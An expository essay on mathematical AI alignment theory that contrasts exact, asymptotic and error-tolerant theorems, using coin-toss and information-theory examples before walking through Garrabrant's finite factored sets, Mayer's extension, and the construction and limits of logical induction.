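# Exact, asymptotic and approximation-robust theorems in AI alignment theory

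## Three kinds of theorem and the programs that prove them

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A smaller group tries to prove theorems about agents in general, meaning systems that build a model of the world and use it to plan towards a goal, because they want guarantees that would cover a system before anyone builds it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did some of the early work, argued in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* that building aligned smarter-than-human systems requires theory that building misaligned ones does not, and that researchers could start on this theory well ahead of time. Alex Altair adds a practical reason in *Agent foundations*: nobody can experiment on powerful agents that do not exist yet, and the data would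 not justify building a dangerous one.

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compares a proof of alignment to a proof in cryptography. If someone proves that a design is aligned within a mathematical model, the only remaining doubt is about the model's assumptions, which is better than having to trust a series of heuristic steps. Someone still has to check those assumptions against the actual machine, just as the user of a provably secure protocol still has to choose a password that is hard to guess.

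One commenter objected to Altair that humans and current AI models are both agents of a sort and available for experiments, and that most pure mathematics never finds a practical use. The form of the theorems strengthens this objection, because an assumption about a real machine usually holds only roughly, if at all.

### One fact about coins, three ways

Let A be a condition and B a conclusion. An exact theorem has the form "if A, then B". Its proof covers only the case where A holds exactly, so it guarantees nothing if A fails even slightly. A limit theorem, also called an asymptotic result, has the form "as n grows, B", where n counts time steps or pieces of data. B gets arbitrarily close to true as n grows, but the theorem guarantees nothing at any particular n. A theorem with an error term has the form "if A fails by at most ε, then B fails by at most f(ε)", where ε is a small number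 and f is a function that the theorem must state. If f(0) = 0, setting ε to zero gives the exact theorem.

Tossing a coin n times and recording the share of heads is enough to show all of these.

In the exact version, if the coin lands heads with probability exactly 1/2, the expected share of heads is exactly 1/2 for any number of tosses n, including n = 1. This is a statement about a perfectly fair coin, which may not exist.

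The limit version is the law of large numbers. As n grows, the share of heads in n independent tosses of a fair coin converges to 1/2 with probability one. This is less practical than it sounds, because the law sets no bound on how long convergence takes. A run of a million heads at the start is compatible with it, since the effect of any finite beginning on the share shrinks to zero as n grows.

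To get a date one needs a rate, which is a bound on how far a quantity still is from its limit after a given finite time. For coins the standard tool is Hoeffding's bound: the probability that the share of heads misses 1/2 by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Suppose the share should land within 0.01 of 1/2, with at most a 5% chance of failure. Then 2·exp(−2n × 0.0001) has to come down to 0.05, which gives

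n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.0001) ≈ 18,445 tosses.

The formula also shows what is expensive. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the tosses, about 1.8 million. Cutting the chance of failure tenfold, to 0.5%, takes only about 30,000. (The bell-curve approximation from introductory statistics gives roughly 9,600 tosses for the original question, so Hoeffding's bound is cautious by a factor of two. In exchange it holds for every n, with no approximation anywhere.)

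Hoeffding's bound gives a sufficient number of tosses, but the figure of 18,445 is for a fair coin. The error-term version relaxes that assumption. If the probability of heads is within ε of 1/2, then so is the expected share of heads, so f(ε) = ε. The two bounds can be combined. If the probability of heads is 0.501, the share of heads after 18,445 tosses is within 0.011 of 1/2 with probability at least 95%.

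Rates and error terms are easy to confuse because both add a margin to an ideal statement. A rate accounts for stopping after finitely many tosses, so the 0.01 shrinks with more tosses. The 0.001 is an error term that accounts for false assumptions, and more tosses won't reduce it.

The theorem's usefulness also depends heavily on f. If f(ε) = ε, an error of 0.0001 in the condition causes an error of at most 0.0001 in the conclusion. If f(ε) = √ε, the same error can cause an error of 0.01, and with a large constant in front of the root, the theorem may be true but too weak to be useful.

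### Measuring dependence in bits

For a coin, the meaning of "fails by ε" is clear because bias is a number. Many conditions in alignment theory instead concern independence, which means that one variable carries no information about another. Theorists measure failures of independence with a few quantities from information theory, which can be explained using only pairs of bits.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to state the value of a random variable. It equals −Σ p·log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible values and p is the probability of each. Two independent tosses of a fair coin have four equally likely outcomes and an entropy of 2 bits. If the second result is instead a copy of the first, only two outcomes remain and the entropy of the pair drops to 1 bit.

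Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one variable by observing another. It equals the sum of the two variables' entropies minus the entropy of the pair, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For independent tosses it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits, and for the copied toss it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the second bit agrees with the first 90% of the time, the mutual information is only about 0.53 bits.

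KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to describe an outcome using one probability distribution when another is correct. In the copied pair, 00 and 11 each have probability one half. A forecaster who wrongly believes the bits are independent gives each of the four strings a probability of one quarter, and so uses 2 bits to describe an outcome that needs only 1. The KL divergence is therefore 1 bit. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions can change the result. If the bits are independent and the forecaster believes one is a copy of the other, the divergence is infinite, because the forecaster gives probability zero to 01, which can occur.

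That 1 bit is also the mutual information of the copied pair, because mutual information is the KL divergence from the true distribution of a pair to the distribution the pair would have if its members were independent. "Independent to within ε bits" therefore means that this divergence is at most ε. This is a fairly demanding condition when ε is small. By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions have a KL divergence of 0.01 bits, the probabilities they give to any event differ by less than 6 percentage points.

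The last notion is conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. For example, a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws one at random and tosses it twice. If an observer knows which coin it is, the first toss doesn't help predict the second. Otherwise, the tosses share about 0.32 bits of information, because a head on the first makes it more likely that the coin is the one that favors heads. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the same example with many rolls of a die of unknown bias. Extra knowledge can also create dependence. Two tosses of a fair coin are independent, but an observer who learns whether they match can work out either one from the other.

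### Four programs

The earliest of the four is logical induction. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues at MIRI described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For instance, it learns to give about 10% to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7. Their guarantees are limit theorems, which hold "either asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit", and they call the algorithm impractical.

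Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which dates from 2018, aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. It builds on learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what an algorithm can learn from data and how quickly. Kosoy wants theorems about rates as well as limits, because an AI that is supposed to learn human values has to be able to do so in a practical amount of time. Such a guarantee is usually a bound on regret, which is how much less reward a learner gets than if it had known its environment from the start. Kosoy's funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes a two-person group, Kosoy and Alex Appel, that had spent about $400,000 in the past year, some of it from MIRI. Appel is first author of a later paper that Kosoy lists, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*.

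Scott Garrabrant, first author of *Logical Induction*, developed finite factored sets in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). He tries to infer temporal order from statistics without fixing a list of variables in advance. Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which inspired the work, starts from such a list. The central result is an exact equivalence between a combinatorial property and conditional independence. Many of the key results require the set of possible worlds to be finite.

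John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea of natural latents. A latent variable is one that people don't observe directly but that helps explain what they do observe, as the temperature of a gas helps explain the motion of its molecules. Wentworth and Lorell ask when two agents that make the same predictions using different internal concepts can be sure of translating one's concepts into the other's. Their theorems include error terms and use KL divergence to measure how far variables are from being independent. Wentworth (2025) reports in *The Plan* that natural latents took up most of 2023 and 2024, and that the main focus has since shifted, though some work on them continued.

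Garrabrant's work suggests that the differences in style between these small programs are not just a matter of temperament. He proved limit theorems in 2016 and exact ones in 2021, and the change seems to have followed a change of problem. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a 2021 podcast interview, he told Daniel Filan that logical induction was built on a notion of time that he did not yet understand, and that he felt he had to go back and understand it. The restriction to finite sets was not purely a preference either, since he had an example with infinite strings of bits in which the main theorem should not be expected to hold.

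Taste did play some part. Garrabrant, who holds a doctorate in combinatorics, told Filan that he had worked out much of the theory in category theory, a more abstract branch of mathematics, before presenting it in combinatorial terms. He trusted his own taste in category theory less, and the combinatorial version requires almost no background. But a category-theoretic version would have been just as exact, so his taste explains the presentation better than it explains the kind of theorem. One researcher is thin evidence, but his case shows that a theorist can change styles and that style depends on the problem as well as the person.

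### Why the style might matter

The difference in style matters in practice when someone tries to use one program's conclusion as another program's condition. Suppose one group proves that A holds in the limit, and a second group has an exact theorem, "if A, then B". A may well be only approximately true at every finite time. If so, the second group's theorem never applies, and nothing follows about B at any finite time.

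Suppose instead that the second group proves a theorem with an error term: whenever A is within ε of holding, B is within f(ε) of holding. If f(ε) shrinks to zero along with ε, B also holds in the limit, and if the first group can supply a rate of convergence, we can calculate a time by which B nearly holds. An exact proof of A also works with a theorem that has an error term, because we can set ε to zero. A mismatch of styles can therefore prevent one program from using another's results, but only in some directions.

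If these programs rarely use each other's results, another possible explanation is that their theorems are about different objects. Two theorems about unrelated objects will not combine even if both are exact. Garrabrant's exact theorems are about ways of dividing up a finite set of possible worlds, and the theorems of logical induction are about the probabilities of sentences. Kosoy studies the rewards of a learner, and Wentworth and Lorell study the hidden variables in a model.

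The difference in style may be what prevents one program from using another's results, or the barrier may be subject matter. If it is style, adding an error term to an exact theorem should be enough to let another program use it. If it is subject matter, the error term will change very little, and the programs still need a translation between their objects.

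## Exact theorems: finite factored sets

Garrabrant doesn't start with a list of variables, so every question about the possible worlds counts as a variable. Pearl's methods fail on such a large collection because many of the variables are functions of others. For example, the values of two bits determine whether they match. Garrabrant therefore replaced Pearl's graphs with finite factored sets. A factored set of four worlds is small enough to show in full.

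### Four worlds

Let the worlds be the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. A partition divides a set into non-empty parts that don't overlap and together cover the set. It amounts to a question, with the parts as its possible answers. Three partitions matter here:

- X, "what is the first bit?", with parts {00, 01} and {10, 11}
- Y, "what is the second bit?", with parts {00, 10} and {01, 11}
- Z, "do the bits differ?", with parts {00, 11} and {01, 10}

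A factorization is a set of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each always leaves exactly one world. X and Y form a factorization, and so do X and Z. For example, if the first bit is 0 and the bits differ, the world must be 01. X, Y and Z together do not form one, because no world has first bit 0, second bit 0 and bits that differ. Garrabrant lists four factorizations of a four-element set in MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the transcript of a talk. These are the three pairs and a trivial factorization, whose single factor W puts each world in its own part.

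A finite factored set is a finite set together with a chosen factorization. The factors act as independent sources that determine everything else about the world. Garrabrant, speaking to Filan, compared them to prime numbers because only a constant comes before them.

The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle its answer. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. One partition is before another if its history is a strictly smaller subset of the other's history. On the four worlds this gives:

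| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | X | Y | X, Y | X and Y are orthogonal, and both are before Z |
| X, Z | X | X, Z | Z | X and Z are orthogonal, and both are before Y |
| Y, Z | Y, Z | Y | Z | Y and Z are orthogonal, and both are before X |
| W | W | W | W | nothing is orthogonal, and nothing is before anything else |

Garrabrant (2021) proved in *Finite Factored Sets* that X is no later than Y exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. The orthogonality facts together therefore determine the order.

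A larger example from the talk is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule depending on their neighbors. The factors are the cells' initial states. A cell's state after one step depends on a block of nine initial cells, and its state after two steps depends on a block of 25. One state is before another if its block lies strictly inside the other's, much as one event's past light cone lies inside another's in physics.

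Conditioning takes more care. Let E be a set of worlds that someone has learned the true world belongs to. The history of X given E is the smallest set H of factors that meets two conditions:

1. Within E, the answers to the factors in H settle X.
2. E allows mixing. Take any two worlds in E, copy the answers to the factors in H from one and the remaining answers from the other, and the resulting world is also in E.

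X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for each part z of Z, their histories given z have no factor in common.

In the MIRI talk, Garrabrant gave no intuition for the second condition and said only that without it a smallest H need not exist. In the four-world example, with X and Y as the factors, suppose we learn that the bits match, so E is {00, 11}. The factor X settles the question X by itself. But mixing the first bit of 00 with the second bit of 11 gives 01, which is outside E, so {X} fails the second condition. {Y} fails in the same way. The history of X given E is therefore {X, Y}, and so is the history of Y. Because these histories overlap, X and Y are not orthogonal given E, although they were orthogonal before we learned that the bits match.

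### The fundamental theorem

A probability distribution on a factored set is one that makes the factors independent, so that the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The central theorem, which Garrabrant proved for every finite factored set, is that X is orthogonal to Y given Z if and only if

P(x∩z) · P(y∩z) = P(x∩y∩z) · P(z)

for every distribution P on the factored set and all parts x, y and z. The equation is ordinary conditional independence, multiplied out so that it still makes sense when z has probability zero.

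The word "every" is doing a lot of work. Take X and Y as factors again, and let the first bit be 0 with probability p and the second with probability r. The probability that the first bit is 0 and the bits match exceeds the value it would have under independence by

p(1 − p)(2r − 1).

If r is exactly 1/2, this is zero for every p, so a fair second coin makes X independent of Z even though the history of Z contains X. Two variables can be independent by coincidence under a single distribution, so the theorem quantifies over all distributions.

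The proof, which Garrabrant remembered as about eight pages, turns events into polynomials. Each part of each factor gets its own variable, so the four worlds with factors X and Y use x₀, x₁, y₀ and y₁. The characteristic polynomial Q of an event has one term for each world in the event, which is the product of the variables for that world's parts. For "the first bit is 0", Q is x₀y₀ + x₀y₁, which equals x₀(y₀ + y₁). For "the bits match", Q is x₀y₀ + x₁y₁, which doesn't factor. Substituting probabilities for the variables gives the probability of the event.

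The polynomial Q is a product of two smaller polynomials when the factors fall into two groups whose answers mix freely inside the event. The rest of the argument has three steps.

1. Suppose X and Y are orthogonal given Z. The polynomials split along the two histories, and Q(x∩z)·Q(y∩z) = Q(x∩y∩z)·Q(z) holds as an identity. Substituting any probabilities gives conditional independence.
2. Conversely, suppose conditional independence holds in every distribution. Then the difference between the two sides is a polynomial that equals zero for all positive values of its variables, since one can rescale any positive values into probabilities. Only the zero polynomial behaves like that, so the identity holds.
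3. It follows that Q(z) divides Q(x∩z)·Q(y∩z). Suppose the two histories given z had a factor b in common. The variables of b belong to one irreducible piece of Q(z). Polynomials factor uniquely, so this piece divides either Q(x∩z) for every x or Q(y∩z) for every y. In the first case, the factors outside the piece are enough to settle X within z, so b was never in the history of X. The second case rules out Y in the same way.

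The definition of history already relies on finiteness. If two sets of factors each settle X, so does their intersection, and Garrabrant obtains the history of X by intersecting all the sets that settle it. This works because there are finitely many such sets, but it can fail for infinite strings of bits. Any infinite tail of a string settles whether the string contains finitely many ones, but no bit belongs to every tail, so the intersection is empty and doesn't settle the question. The polynomials also need finitely many terms.

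On a fixed finite factored set, the theorem tolerates small enough deviations from independence, even though steps 2 and 3 rely on a polynomial being exactly zero or exactly dividing another. There are only finitely many of these difference polynomials, and each one that isn't identically zero is clearly different from zero at some distribution. For example, p(1 − p)(2r − 1) reaches 1/4. So there is a threshold such that if two questions are within that distance of independence in every distribution, they are exactly orthogonal.

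But nobody observes every distribution. An analyst with data has one, and small errors start to matter there.

### Inferring time from two bits

Suppose a device takes in a bit X and outputs the opposite bit as Y. It fails 10% of the time, whatever the input, and then outputs X unchanged. X is 1 in 90% of cases. The pairs (X, Y) = 00, 01, 10 and 11 then have probabilities 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%. An analyst knows these four probabilities but not which bit is the input.

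Pearl's method can't settle the order from X and Y alone. They are dependent, so X may influence Y, Y may influence X, or something else may influence both. In the MIRI talk, Garrabrant also considers Z, which records whether the bits differ. The first bit is 0 with probability 10%, and the bits differ with probability 90%. The product is 9%, which equals the probability of 01. The other three combinations of X and Z values also match their products, so X is independent of Z.

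The theorem concerns independence in all distributions, but the analyst has only one, so the next step requires an assumption. Garrabrant told Filan that, given a lot of data, it is reasonable to treat variables that look independent as orthogonal in whatever structure produced the data. He also allows that the underlying factored set may be larger than the four visible worlds, with many hidden worlds that look alike to the analyst, so a conclusion counts only if it holds in every factored set that fits the data.

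Write H(X) for the history of X in any such set. The inference goes as follows.

- Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(Z). None is in H(Z), because X and Z are orthogonal. So H(X) lies inside H(Y).
- X and Y together with Z are symmetrical enough to repeat the argument with X and Z exchanged, so H(Z) also lies inside H(Y).
- Z is not a constant, so H(Z) has at least one factor in it. That factor is in H(Y) and not in H(X).

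H(X) is therefore strictly smaller than H(Y), and X comes before Y. This order is correct for the device, and the analyst inferred it from two variables without any experiment.

Garrabrant also interprets the result as being about concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. Someone could describe it by its number and by an artificial property, "grue", that combines number and color. The same proof shows that color comes before grueness, which partly formalizes the idea that color is the more basic concept. He suggested to Filan that the individual neurons of a neural network might, like grue, be poor variables for describing what the network computes.

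If the device is slightly worse, failing 11% of the time when the input is 0 and still 10% when the input is 1, then 0.1 percentage points move from 01 to 00. The probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11 become 1.1%, 8.9%, 81% and 9%. The bits now match 10.1% of the time, so independence would require 00 to have probability 1.01%. X and Z are therefore no longer independent, although their mutual information is only about 0.00007 bits. With a standard test at the 5% level, an analyst would need roughly 80,000 observations for an 80% chance of detecting the dependence.

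An analyst who knows the new probabilities exactly can no longer infer the order of input and output, although the input still comes first in the device. By the theorem, any dependence between X and Z in a single distribution proves that they are not orthogonal. The trivial factored set, whose only factor is W, fits every distribution on the four worlds, including this one, and in that set X and Y have the same history.

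At least the method gives no answer here instead of a wrong one. With finite data, though, a larger sample can prevent a correct conclusion. An analyst with 1,000 observations will usually find no dependence between X and Z, treat them as orthogonal, and correctly conclude that X comes first. An analyst with ten million will detect the dependence and be unable to draw that conclusion.

### The case for exactness

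The best argument for an exact theorem is that the theory is about structure, and a probability distribution is only one way of learning about structure. Garrabrant described orthogonality to Filan as a combinatorial fragment of independence and said that many of his favorite parts of the framework aren't really about probability. If two questions are orthogonal, it is possible to change the answer to one without changing the answer to the other. He hopes to use factored sets to model agents that are part of the world they reason about, where researchers now tend to use graphs. In such a model, the theorist specifies factors that don't overlap, so no ε is needed within the model, though there may be plenty of doubt about whether the model fits anything.

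Exactness also makes facts easy to combine. If X is orthogonal to each of Y and V, it is orthogonal to the pair. Garrabrant calls this property composition, and probabilistic independence lacks it. When two fair coins are flipped, whether the results differ is independent of each result but determined by both together. The proof about the two bits used only statements that one set is contained in another, and a theorist can chain a hundred of those without introducing any error. If each step were approximate, the errors would usually add up.

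On a given finite factored set, a computer can test any claim of orthogonality by enumeration. Twenty factors have about a million subsets, which a computer can check quickly. Enumeration is less practical for inference, where the analyst doesn't know the factored set. A set of eight worlds has 1,681 factorizations, and a set of sixteen has about 182 billion. Allowing hidden worlds makes the search harder still, because if one factored set fits the data, infinitely many do. In the MIRI talk, Garrabrant listed as an open problem whether temporal inference is decidable, meaning whether any algorithm is guaranteed to settle every case.

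Finally, an exact theorem doesn't require choosing a measure of error, which is difficult because measures can disagree about how far a distribution is from independence. Suppose we replace the worsened device with two independent coins, X and Y, where X shows 0 in 10% of tosses and Y in 50.5%. X and Z are then slightly dependent. Measured by the largest gap between a joint probability and the matching product, the device and the coins are equally far from making X independent of Z, at 0.0009. Measured in bits, the device is almost three times as far away, at 0.00007 against 0.000026.

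By either measure, a tolerance wide enough to recover the inference about the device also treats X and Z as independent in the coin example, which leads to a contradiction. X would be orthogonal to both Y and Z, and therefore to the pair (Y, Z). Because the pair determines X, X would also be orthogonal to itself. Only a constant is orthogonal to itself, and X is not constant, so no factored set fits. The exact version correctly infers that X and Y are orthogonal and that both come before Z.

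This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to add an error term. But it favors exactness less than it seems to, because anyone who works from data has already chosen a tolerance, the significance level. Only the first argument holds up, and it covers factored sets that are stipulated but not those that are inferred.

### Coincidences and coarse views

Garrabrant rules out accidental independence by assuming that probabilities are in "general position", meaning that they avoid special coincidences. In the expression p(1 − p)(2r − 1), the coincidence happens only at r = 1/2. If r is drawn from a continuous range, it equals 1/2 with probability zero. Pearl's theory needs a similar assumption.

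But a probability of exactly 1/2 is very common, since a reasoner with no grounds for preferring either of two outcomes will often assign it. For two fair coins, X, Y and Z are independent in every pair, so the two-bit argument implies both that X is before Y and that Y is before X. Garrabrant conceded to Filan that neither his framework nor Pearl's can handle rational probabilities of this kind. Filan thought the problem was worse, since a computer can only output computable numbers and the assumption seems to exclude all of them. Garrabrant tentatively proposed attaching a group of symmetries to the factored set, so that a model can require two factors to have the same distribution, but he didn't expect the fundamental theorem to carry over in its present form.

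He has also pointed out a limitation that affects the typical case, so it seems more serious to me than rare coincidences would be.

An observer usually sees far fewer outcomes than there are underlying worlds. If the worlds are grouped into outcomes at random, Garrabrant expects only trivial cases of orthogonality among the questions the observer can answer.

The factored structure may constrain the visible distribution in other ways. Ten two-valued factors have ten free probabilities, while a distribution over twenty visible outcomes has nineteen. The distributions these factors can produce therefore form a surface of at most ten dimensions in the nineteen-dimensional space of all distributions. Garrabrant suggested inferring time from that surface. This method would also be exact, in that even a small error can move a distribution off the surface.

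### Infinite sets

Garrabrant acknowledged in the MIRI talk that he had assumed finiteness throughout, often because he needed it but sometimes when he didn't. He gave Filan a counterexample with infinite strings of bits, in which each bit is a factor. The two questions are whether the string is all zeros and whether it is all ones. If the bits are independent, at least one of these strings has probability zero, so the two questions are independent in every such distribution. Yet the answer to each depends on every bit, so their histories overlap completely.

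He suspected that the theorem would still hold if there were finitely many factors but they could take infinitely many values. Matthias Mayer proved a version of this for measurable spaces, which are sets with a fixed collection of events that can be assigned probabilities. Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) then removed the limit on the number of factors.

Mayer starts from any family of independent random sources and asks which other independencies must follow. The history of X given Z becomes a random set of sources, because which sources matter can depend on the value of Z. He considers all distributions that keep the sources independent and have the same probability-zero events as a chosen reference distribution. He proves that X and Y are independent given Z in every such distribution if and only if their histories given Z are disjoint with probability one.

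The reference distribution handles Garrabrant's counterexample. It gives probability zero to at least one of the two special strings, so the question about that string counts as a constant and has an empty history. Whether a string has finitely many ones depends only on its tail. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, this happens with probability zero or one when the bits are independent, so that question is a constant too.

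The simple form of the mixing condition fails for continuous sources. In the finite case, it is enough to check that the worlds left after conditioning form a rectangle, meaning every combination of some values of one group of sources with some values of the rest. Mayer constructs a Z on two continuous sources for which this is not enough. Learning Z leaves four possibilities, two values of the first source combined with two of the second. But Z stretches the space unevenly, and in one version the combination of the two upper values has only 15/16 of the weight of each of the others. The lower value of each source then has probability 0.508. If the sources were independent given Z, the two lower values would occur together with probability 0.258, but the actual probability is 0.254.

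The same example shows why the theorem needs a reference distribution. If we put equal weight on only the four corners of one rectangle, the sources remain independent after conditioning, but under the uniform distribution they don't. So no single definition of history works for both distributions.

Mayer conjectures that one can recover the rectangle test as a limit of finite cases, and leaves the question of continuous-time processes open. His theorem is more general than Garrabrant's but tolerates no more error. It ignores only events of probability zero, but the worsened device differs from the original by 0.1 percentage points.

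When he presented the earlier extension, Mayer wrote that he expected good approximation theorems for orthogonality that would let more data gradually refine a view of what is structurally independent. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published one. The AI Alignment Forum's *Finite Factored Sets* page lists introductions, toy examples and a reformulation by Mayer. The fundamental theorem has no known version with an error term.

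## Limit theorems: logical induction

A factored set never changes, so theorems about it need no notion of time. Logical induction describes a reasoner that revises its beliefs as it computes, and nearly all of its guarantees describe the reasoner's behavior in the limit.

The reasoner is uncertain about mathematics, which ordinary probability theory does not allow. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. So a reasoner that obeys these laws must already know every digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a reasoner that can be unsure of a digit until it has had time to calculate it, but still assigns sensible probabilities in the meantime.

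### A market in sentences

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market that opens once a day. On day n, a program sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ of a formal language. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.

A second program, the deductive process, outputs a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

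A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a rule that turns the prices so far, including today's, into an order to buy or sell shares. An efficient trader must output its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and the size of the order must vary continuously with the prices.

Some sentences have neither a proof nor a refutation, so their shares never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every plausible world, meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with Boolean logic and the sentences proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a trader risks only a fixed sum for a potentially unlimited gain.

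Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader could lose the 50 cents paid for each share. Afterwards every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents every day from then on and exploits the market. A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. If "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ can be proved, a trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5 on a portfolio worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

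A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This criterion weakens the Dutch book argument, an old test of rationality that a reasoner fails if a bookmaker could devise a set of bets sure to win against the reasoner. A bookmaker who knows a theorem the reasoner doesn't can always devise such bets, so passing the test requires omniscience. The logical induction criterion considers only traders that run in polynomial time, and a market fails it only if one of them wins an unlimited amount.

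Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one from two opposing programs. The first, a trading firm, combines the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders, gives each a range of fixed budgets, and puts less weight on those further down the list. The second, a market maker, looks for prices at which the firm's combined order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist because the traders' orders vary continuously with prices. Without continuity, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, making money at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do nothing at some price in between.

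The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1, so the firm never gains more than $1. If any trader on the list exploited the market, the firm would too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's bets and the budgets limit what the others can lose. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

### Four consequences

The first consequence is convergence: for every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) approaches a limit as n grows.

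The second is coherence in the limit, which means that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. In the limit, every theorem has price 1, every refutable sentence has price 0, and the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the two prices whenever φ and ψ contradict each other. An algorithm by Abram Demski had already achieved this before 2016. Getting theorems right in the limit is easier still, since a program can price every sentence at 0 and raise a sentence's price to 1 when its proof appears. I'll call this program the copying market and use it for comparison.

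Unlike the copying market, a logical inductor can learn to assign high prices to theorems before they are proved. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems that an efficient program can write down one after another, however hard they are to prove. In a logical inductor, P_n(φ_n) approaches 1. For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but there is no general proof of this. Anyone can prove the claim for input n by running the program, but this may take far longer than n days. For all large enough n, a logical inductor prices the nth claim close to 1 by day n, because it has learned the pattern from earlier cases.

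The last consequence is calibration. Suppose that, in a sequence of sentences that all have proofs or refutations, the market prices infinitely many at about 80% when their turn comes. If the share of these that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. The share need not converge, however. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in a cluster are all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to compute. A price of 50% is reasonable for each sentence. But when a cluster ends, it makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the share of true ones is at least 90% after a true cluster and at most 10% after a false one. If both kinds of cluster keep occurring, the share never converges, and the theorem guarantees only that it comes close to 50% infinitely often.

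### Why prices settle

The proof of convergence is short, and the other proofs follow the same plan. Suppose the price of φ never settles. Then it crosses some gap infinitely often, say from below 40 cents to above 60. A trader can buy one share when the price is below 40 cents, sell it when the price is above 60, and repeat. Each round earns at least 20 cents. At worst the trader is left with one worthless share that cost less than 40 cents, so its losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the price crosses each gap only finitely often and must converge.

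This version breaks one rule because the trader switches abruptly at 40 and 60 cents. The trader in the full proof starts buying at 45 cents and owns its whole share by 40. It starts selling at 55 and has sold everything by 60. It also tracks its holdings and never owns more than one share. Otherwise it might buy 10, then 100, then 1,000 shares in successive rounds. Every completed round would make a profit, but the trader wouldn't count as exploiting the market because the amount at risk would grow without bound.

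Write p for the middle of the gap (here 0.5) and ε for half its width (0.1). The trader's cash is then always at least

−p + (ε/2) × (total number of shares bought and sold so far).

Each round consists of buying one share and selling one, and adds at least 10 cents in cash. The contradiction arises only if the price crosses the gap infinitely many times, because only then does the cash grow without bound. The theorem therefore allows a price to cross the gap a billion times and then stop crossing it.

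### No date and no usable algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues say a market learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches the right value, but they warn that "it may take a very long time for convergence to occur". They also prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. Its prices for the first million days can therefore be nonsense, just as a million heads at the start of a series of coin flips don't violate the law of large numbers.

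Garrabrant and colleagues write, "Logical inductors are not intended for practical use." The market maker finds its prices by brute force, testing each candidate against every combination of truth values for the sentences in the firm's order. With 300 sentences there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They give no figure for the running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices.

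These are separate problems. With a much faster computer, we would get each day's prices sooner, but we still wouldn't know which day's prices to trust.

### Why no algorithm can supply the date

A better theorem might provide the missing date. Suppose there were a computable function t such that, for every sentence φ, the price of φ stays within 1/3 of its limit from day t(φ) onward. Then the following procedure would work on any sentence.

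1. Compute t(φ), run the market until that day and read the price of φ.
2. If φ is provable, its limit is 1, so the price is at least 2/3. If φ is refutable, its limit is 0, so the price is at most 1/3.
3. Answer "yes" if the price is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise.

The procedure always finishes. It answers "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one. (For sentences that are neither, it doesn't matter what it answers.)

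No such procedure exists for a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic. Given any candidate procedure, one can use a standard trick to write a program q that has access to its own code and runs the procedure on the sentence "q outputs 1". The program then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Either way q halts, and the theory can prove what q outputs by tracing its steps. The sentence is therefore refutable if the answer was "yes" and provable if it was "no". The procedure is wrong in both cases, so the function t can't exist.

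The same argument works for any margin below 1/2. It requires only that a program computes the prices and that they approach 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences. It doesn't use traders, so any replacement for logical induction that meets these two conditions would have the same limitation.

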